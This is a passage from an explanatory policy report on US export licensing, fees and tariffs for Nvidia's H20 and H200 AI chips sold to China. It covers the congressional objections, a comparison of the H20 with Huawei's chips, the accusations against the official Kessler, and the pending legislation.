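The tariff could still violate the Export Clause. The detour brings the chips into an American state before they go to China, so the government can no longer argue that they were never exported from one. Its best defense is that the tariff taxes the import, before the export begins. In *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on cheese that a manufacturer had made for export, because exporters are not immune from ordinary taxes on all similar goods. But Trump's tariff exempts chips imported for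 American data centers and several other domestic uses. If nearly all the chips it taxes are bound for China, a court might treat it as an export tax collected at import.

### How Trump and Huang arrived at 25 percent

Huang told lawmakers on December 1, 2026, that "President Trump started at 50 percent," according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). Huang said he thought that was too high and suggested 15 percent, then accepted when Trump decided on 25 percent. He called the chance to compete in China "a big gift for us".

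Teter remembered the discussions a little differently, testifying that Trump had been "casting around", asking what would happen if he added a fee of 5, 10, 15 or 25 percent. Gooding recounts this alongside the H20 testimony, but AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026), a Reuters report, ties it to the H200, which fits Huang's account better. According to Reuters, Teter also said Huang had told Trump that a 25 percent fee would make the sales unviable. Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips in a single quarter, so Huang was either mistaken or bargaining.

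The two methods can take different amounts from the same sales. A share of revenue depends on what the Chinese customer pays, while a tariff depends on the value of the goods when they enter the United States. That value may be lower, for example if the chips come in under an earlier sale, before the seller adds its full markup. For $1 billion of sales in China:

| Charge | Amount it applies to | Government receives |
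|---|---|---|
| 15 percent of revenue | $1 billion | $150 million |
| 25 percent tariff, import value equal to the sale price | $1 billion | $250 million |
| 25 percent tariff, import value 80 percent of the sale price | $800 million | $200 million |
| 25 percent tariff, import value 60 percent of the sale price | $600 million | $150 million |

The tariff would bring in no more than the old arrangement if the import value were 60 percent of the sale price. The tariff on Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Hopper sales would be at most $600 million.

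A company would owe a share of revenue only once it had revenue, but an importer normally owes a tariff when the goods arrive in the United States, so it will already have paid if China then refuses to let the chips in. Importers can often reclaim duties on goods they re-export, so the tariff raises money from these sales only if the government withholds that refund.

### The objection to selling licenses

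Even if the payment were lawful, it would raise a question about the purpose of export controls. Collecting 15 percent of a chip's price does not make the chip safer to sell to China. If the chip is already safe to sell, the government has no security reason to restrict it and is only charging for permission.

Cameron recalled that when the arrangement became public, Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, told the Associated Press, "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either." After Huang's testimony, Meeks said the administration had put national security "up for sale".

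The administration answered that it had given up nothing important. Trump called the H20 obsolete in August 2025, and Bessent said its sale raised no security concern. On this view, the government had decided that the chip was safe to sell and then obtained something for taxpayers from a profitable business. The January rule gives this view some support, since it sets security conditions for the H200 that an exporter cannot avoid by paying.

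But this answer explains why the government allowed the sales, not why it charged for them. It is also hard to reconcile with the security grounds the same administration gave for restricting the H20 in April 2025. The bargaining over percentages also supports the critics' case, because neither Trump's account nor Huang's connects the rates to any estimate of risk.

A government that earns money from exceptions also has a reason to keep restrictions it no longer needs, or to relax restrictions it still needs. Bessent soon presented the 15 percent arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China, according to Fortune. When lawmakers asked Huang about selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a more advanced generation than the H200, he said the company would "of course comply" if the government wanted 25 percent of those sales too.

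## What did lawmakers and security analysts object to, and how did officials answer?

Most critics of the July 2025 reversal objected to the H20 sales themselves, whatever the government charged for them. They argued that the sales would help China build and run advanced AI, benefit the Chinese military, and leave American buyers short of chips. Officials answered that China already had a comparable chip, and that it was better for Chinese developers to depend on American technology than on Huawei's.

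### The letters of July 2025

Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, wrote to Lutnick on July 18 (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He thought officials should compare the H20 with the chips Chinese companies could buy at home in large numbers, rather than with the best American chips, which made it look weak. He proposed a limit set slightly above what China could make for itself, which would move as Chinese technology changed.

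Moolenaar asked for a briefing by August 8 on eight subjects, including how many H20s would go to China, who would receive them, and what had changed since April. News of the first H20 licenses came out on the day of the deadline.

Twenty former officials and policy analysts, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security advisor in Trump's first term, sent Lutnick a letter on July 28, published by the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). The same day, five senior Democratic senators wrote that the H20 and MI308 "give the PRC capabilities that its domestically-developed chipsets cannot" (Office of Senator Warner, *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration’s Decision*, 2025). A day later Slotkin (2025), the one Democrat who had voted to confirm Kessler, compared the sales to Truman giving the Soviet Union nuclear material. The comparison is a stretch, since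 Nvidia had sold the H20 in China without a license until April.

The Commerce Department made a similar point in its reply to the senators, according to *Nvidia defends H20 GPU sales to China amid criticism from Democratic senators* (Combs, 2025). A spokesperson said that the Biden administration had not restricted the H20 and that the department would consider license applications carefully. The claim about the Biden administration is true, but the assurance of careful review is harder to accept because Nvidia had announced two weeks earlier that the government had promised to grant the licenses.

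Some critics worried more about the precedent. Export Compliance Daily quoted Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, as writing that China had tried for more than 40 years to make American security controls negotiable. "They have finally succeeded," he wrote. He asked why allies should restrict their own sales of chipmaking equipment if Washington would trade its restrictions away. Sacks responded to such criticism by saying that the United States still did not sell China its best chips, and he called the H20 "heavily deprecated". A month earlier, Bessent had described it to Congress as "a very upper-end chip but not the highest-end chip".

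### Why memory bandwidth matters

The technical case against the H20 rests on its memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a chip can reread a model's parameters for each piece of text, or token. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, and runs on a single chip. For each token:

- Reading 70 gigabytes takes the H20 about 17.5 milliseconds, at 4.0 terabytes per second. The H100 needs 20.9, at 3.35.
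- The arithmetic, at about two operations per parameter, takes the H20 0.47 milliseconds and the H100 0.07.

Memory access takes up nearly all the running time on both chips, so the H20 is about 19 percent faster. This is close to the 20 percent that Patel and colleagues estimated in 2023. The Institute for Progress (IFP) repeated their figure in April 2025, and the 20 former officials and analysts relied on IFP, so all three figures come from the same estimate.

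A chip can also serve many conversations together. It then reads the parameters once for all of them, but it has to do the arithmetic separately for each. If reading and arithmetic overlap, the slower one sets the pace:

| Conversations at once | H20, milliseconds per token | H100, milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 20.9 |
| 32 | 17.5 | 20.9 |
| 64 | 30.3 | 20.9 |
| 128 | 60.5 | 20.9 |

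In this simplified case the H20 loses its lead at about 44 conversations, but long outputs help it. The chip keeps a record of each conversation, which grows with the text, and must reread that record for every token. Conversations can't share these records. A reasoning model, which may write thousands of tokens before it answers, therefore puts much more of the load on memory. "Faster than the H100" is a fair description of the H20 for some jobs and badly wrong for others. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) makes the more careful claim that the H20 is highly competitive on price for some inference workloads.

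Critics also argued that inference had become part of building a model. According to IFP, developers now run models to generate training data and to carry out reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by making many attempts at a task. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* made a similar case for tighter controls.

Leicht disagreed in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*. He argued that a country with only H20s could not build a competitive frontier model, so the H20 was a chip for deploying AI, not for developing it. He added that a ban would suggest to China that the United States wanted to hold back China's general growth as well as its most advanced AI. Leicht is right about a country with only H20s, but Chinese companies also had older Nvidia chips and Huawei's. They could train on those and use H20s for work that depends on memory.

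### What Chinese developers did with the H20

Moolenaar wrote that the H20 had directly enabled DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, but this claim was too strong. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that it had trained R1 on 512 H800s, an older Nvidia chip. H20s may have helped in other ways, such as running the finished model.

He also cited IFP's allegation that Tencent had broken the supercomputer rule with H20s. US regulations define a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 200 single-precision petaflops (200 quadrillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers) within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP put the threshold at about 2,700 H20s, while Moolenaar's letter put it at about 4,550. The estimates differ because IFP used the H20's speed of 74 trillion operations per second in a reduced-precision format, while Moolenaar's number matches its speed of 44 trillion at full 32-bit precision.

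The choice affects the strength of the evidence. IFP calculated that Tencent would have needed four to nine months to train its Hunyuan-Large model on 2,700 H20s, and thought it unlikely that the company had taken so long. With 4,550 chips, the same job takes roughly two and a half to five months, which is much easier to believe. IFP also acknowledged that Tencent's published instructions mention H20s only for fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training. Tencent may well have built such a supercomputer, but this evidence doesn't support Moolenaar's claim that it "almost certainly" did.

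### Did Huawei have an equivalent chip?

Bessent said on July 15 that the H20 "could be sold" if Chinese manufacturers already had an equivalent, and suggested that Huawei did. Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, was better than the H20 for training but apparently slower at inference (running trained models), which was the main use customers bought the H20 for. The 910C comes close to the H100 in raw computing power on paper, while the H20 has only about 15 percent of the H100's. But the 910C reportedly ran trained models at about 60 percent of the H100's speed, so if the H20 is 20 percent faster than the H100 at that task, it is about twice as fast as the 910C.

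IFP pointed out that BIS's own definition of foreign availability also requires a comparable product in sufficient quantities to make the American control ineffective. Moolenaar argued that if Huawei could make only 200,000 chips in 2025, as Kessler had estimated, a ban on the H20 was unlikely to shift much demand to Chinese chips.

He contrasted it with the more than 14 million AI chips that he said American companies would deploy that year. That number looks high, since Huang said Nvidia would make four to five million, but the gap is enormous either way. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, collected other estimates of Huawei's 2025 output:

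- People familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000 chips.
- The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies, but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it lacked high-bandwidth memory.

McGuire calculated that even if Huawei made 800,000 Ascend 910Cs, double the highest public estimate, it would produce only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia did that year. Khan and colleagues put Chinese production at 1 to 4 percent of American production in 2025, and 1 to 2 percent in 2026. They assumed that the United States and its allies would maintain and strengthen controls on chipmaking equipment.

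In 2026, Feith, another signer of the July 28 letter, wrote that Huawei's newest chip still lagged Nvidia's 2022 H100. These analysts favor export controls, and Feith took his production estimate from IFP, so it is not independent confirmation. Still, the critics were right about quantity, because Huawei remains far behind even under McGuire's deliberately generous assumptions.

### How much computing power the sales would add

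IFP divided the reported $16 billion of Chinese orders by a price of about $12,000 per chip and got 1.33 million H20s, more than China already had. It described the order as over six times the size of Colossus, the xAI cluster in Memphis that was then the world's largest. That is correct by number of chips, but Colossus used the much more powerful H100, so the order had about the same raw computing power as Colossus.

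| Chips | Worth in H100s, by raw computing power | Worth in H100s, by inference speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.33 million H20s | about 200,000 | about 1.6 million |
| 200,000 Ascend 910Cs | about 120,000 | about 120,000 |

The table uses the 20 percent advantage for the H20 and makes the rough assumption that a 910C is worth 60 percent of an H100 for both training and inference. On these assumptions, the order would have provided two-thirds more training capacity than Huawei's yearly output and about 13 times as much inference capacity.

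Very little of this happened under the August licenses, because China discouraged purchases. Nvidia's licensed H20 sales came to $60 million, or about 5,000 chips at IFP's price. The H200 could add far more. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* estimated that the January 2026 rule allowed sales of about 900,000 H200-equivalents, or roughly two years of Chinese production.

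### Keeping China dependent on American chips

Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough chips to keep its developers dependent on American technology. Huang has long made the same argument. Sacks said, "We don't want to create demand for Huawei," and Bessent warned of a "digital Belt and Road" if other countries replaced American chips with Chinese ones.

This argument has some merit. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips have to rework it to change suppliers. Combs also cites a report by the investment bank Jefferies that export controls had pushed China to build up its own chipmaking. But H20 sales could take business from Huawei only if Huawei had chips left to sell. Khan and colleagues argued that Huawei's output would fall well short of Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's supply without replacing Huawei's. They also expected Beijing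 to protect its chipmakers by requiring some buyers to use domestic chips, whatever Washington allowed.

China's response to the August licenses damaged the dependence argument, since Beijing was willing to do without the H20. It was also awkward for the critics, because the five senators had cited the importance China placed on getting such chips as proof of what they could do, and within weeks China was turning the H20 away. McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. The approval of the H200 that December fits his explanation, but China's later reluctance to let H200s in fits it less well, unless Beijing was holding out for Blackwells.

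### Military use

The former officials and analysts expected the Chinese military to use the H20 and the AI models that run on it. They cited China's policy of adapting civilian technology for military use and a State Department statement that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. Nvidia replied that the H20 "does not enhance anyone's military capabilities" and that the US government had "full visibility and authority over every H20 transaction".

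An export license can name the buyer without showing what happens after the sale. A civilian company can train or run a model on H20s and supply that model to the military, which never has to own the chips. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Moolenaar alleged in a January 2026 letter to Lutnick that Nvidia's products were connected to the People's Liberation Army in this way through DeepSeek. This makes indirect military benefit more plausible than Nvidia's denial implies, but nobody has publicly shown that a particular Chinese weapon or military system depends on H20s.

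### Scarce memory and factory capacity

Senator Warren complained that American companies and universities were waiting months for chips while the administration put China first. According to the July 28 letter, H20s use many of the same components, and the same production and packaging facilities, as the Blackwell chips that American companies wanted, so making more H20s could mean making fewer Blackwells.

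This objection applied less to the H20s Nvidia had already made, since selling them to China would not have used any factory time. It was sound for new production as long as supply was tight, a qualification Khan and colleagues also included in their version. BIS evidently took the concern seriously, since it made protecting American supply a condition of H200 licenses.

### Mast's accusations against Kessler

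In December 2026, Mast, the House Foreign Affairs chairman, accused Kessler himself of having "outsourced" his oversight to Nvidia, doing everything he could to help the company evade export controls, and ignoring chip smuggling (Caputo and Curi, 2026, *Top Republican alleges larger Nvidia China scandal*). "I think he's the one that's guilty in all of this," Mast said.

The main evidence is Teter's testimony, as summarized in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). According to the committee's Republican majority, Teter said that:

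1. Around early 2026, Kessler sent him proposed security conditions for H200 sales to China.
2. Teter shared them with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits.
3. Teter combined the companies' views and, at Kessler's request, presented them on a call with several US government agencies.

Nvidia collected Chinese buyers' objections to rules meant to restrain them, and Kessler invited the company to present those objections. This gives some support to the charge that he relied too heavily on Nvidia, although regulators often consult the companies they regulate, and BIS needed to know whether the buyers could meet its conditions. The committee claims in a heading that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions, but its summary does not establish that BIS adopted any of their edits.

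The evidence on smuggling is more mixed. Teter said he had asked Kessler about an investigation of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, and that Kessler directed him to the enforcement officials. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open case. Caputo and Curi report that Teter had invoked Kessler's name in a way that raised suspicions of interference, but also that the case went to the Justice Department. Bessent has separately blamed Commerce for the delay in restricting Megaspeed, saying that Treasury, Defense and State all wanted the restrictions (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*).

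None of this concerns the H20 decision of July 2025.

The Commerce Department rejected the accusations. It said Kessler had made export controls "stronger than ever before", citing a rise in penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. It also said Lutnick had "full confidence" in Kessler. International Business Times' *'The Spy Is Really One Of The Smallest Parts'* (2026) reports that, according to the department, authorities had also charged more than 300 individuals and five corporations.

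The increase is large, but 2024 was a low starting point. In April 2023, BIS fined the hard drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to Huawei, nearly as much as all of its 2025 penalties combined. Total penalties across all industries also don't show whether Kessler favored one company. Lutnick has agreed to testify before Congress about Nvidia, according to The National's *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agrees to testify before Congress on Nvidia* (2026).

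### The bills in Congress

In August 2025, Moolenaar expanded his proposal for a moving limit, calling for China's total AI computing power to be held to 10 percent of the American level, according to LatestLY's *US Lawmaker Urges Rolling Restrictions on AI Chip Exports*. The limit for individual chips would need to specify what it measures, because the H20 has less computing power than Huawei's 910C but performs better at inference.

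One of the bills that have advanced furthest is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Republican Senator Jim Banks got into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). It would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The H200 would stay under case-by-case review. The bill would stop the administration from loosening export controls further but would not undo its decisions on the H20 or the H200.

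Lawmakers are considering two other measures alongside it. The Match Act deals with chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. One method that IFP recommends measures how quickly a chip responds to a signal from a known server. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick response proves that the chip is nearby. The Asia Society Center for China Analysis' *America's Technology Siege Is Working* argues that such checks would make it safer to sell chips to other countries, because the government could tell if the chips had moved to China. The checks would not reveal who was using a chip that BIS had already licensed for China.

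Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed its defense bill and the Senate version had cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last needed to attach them to the final package, which negotiators expected to release within days.

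As of December 4, 2026, none of the three was law. A similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. The Senate added it to its defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final version that December.
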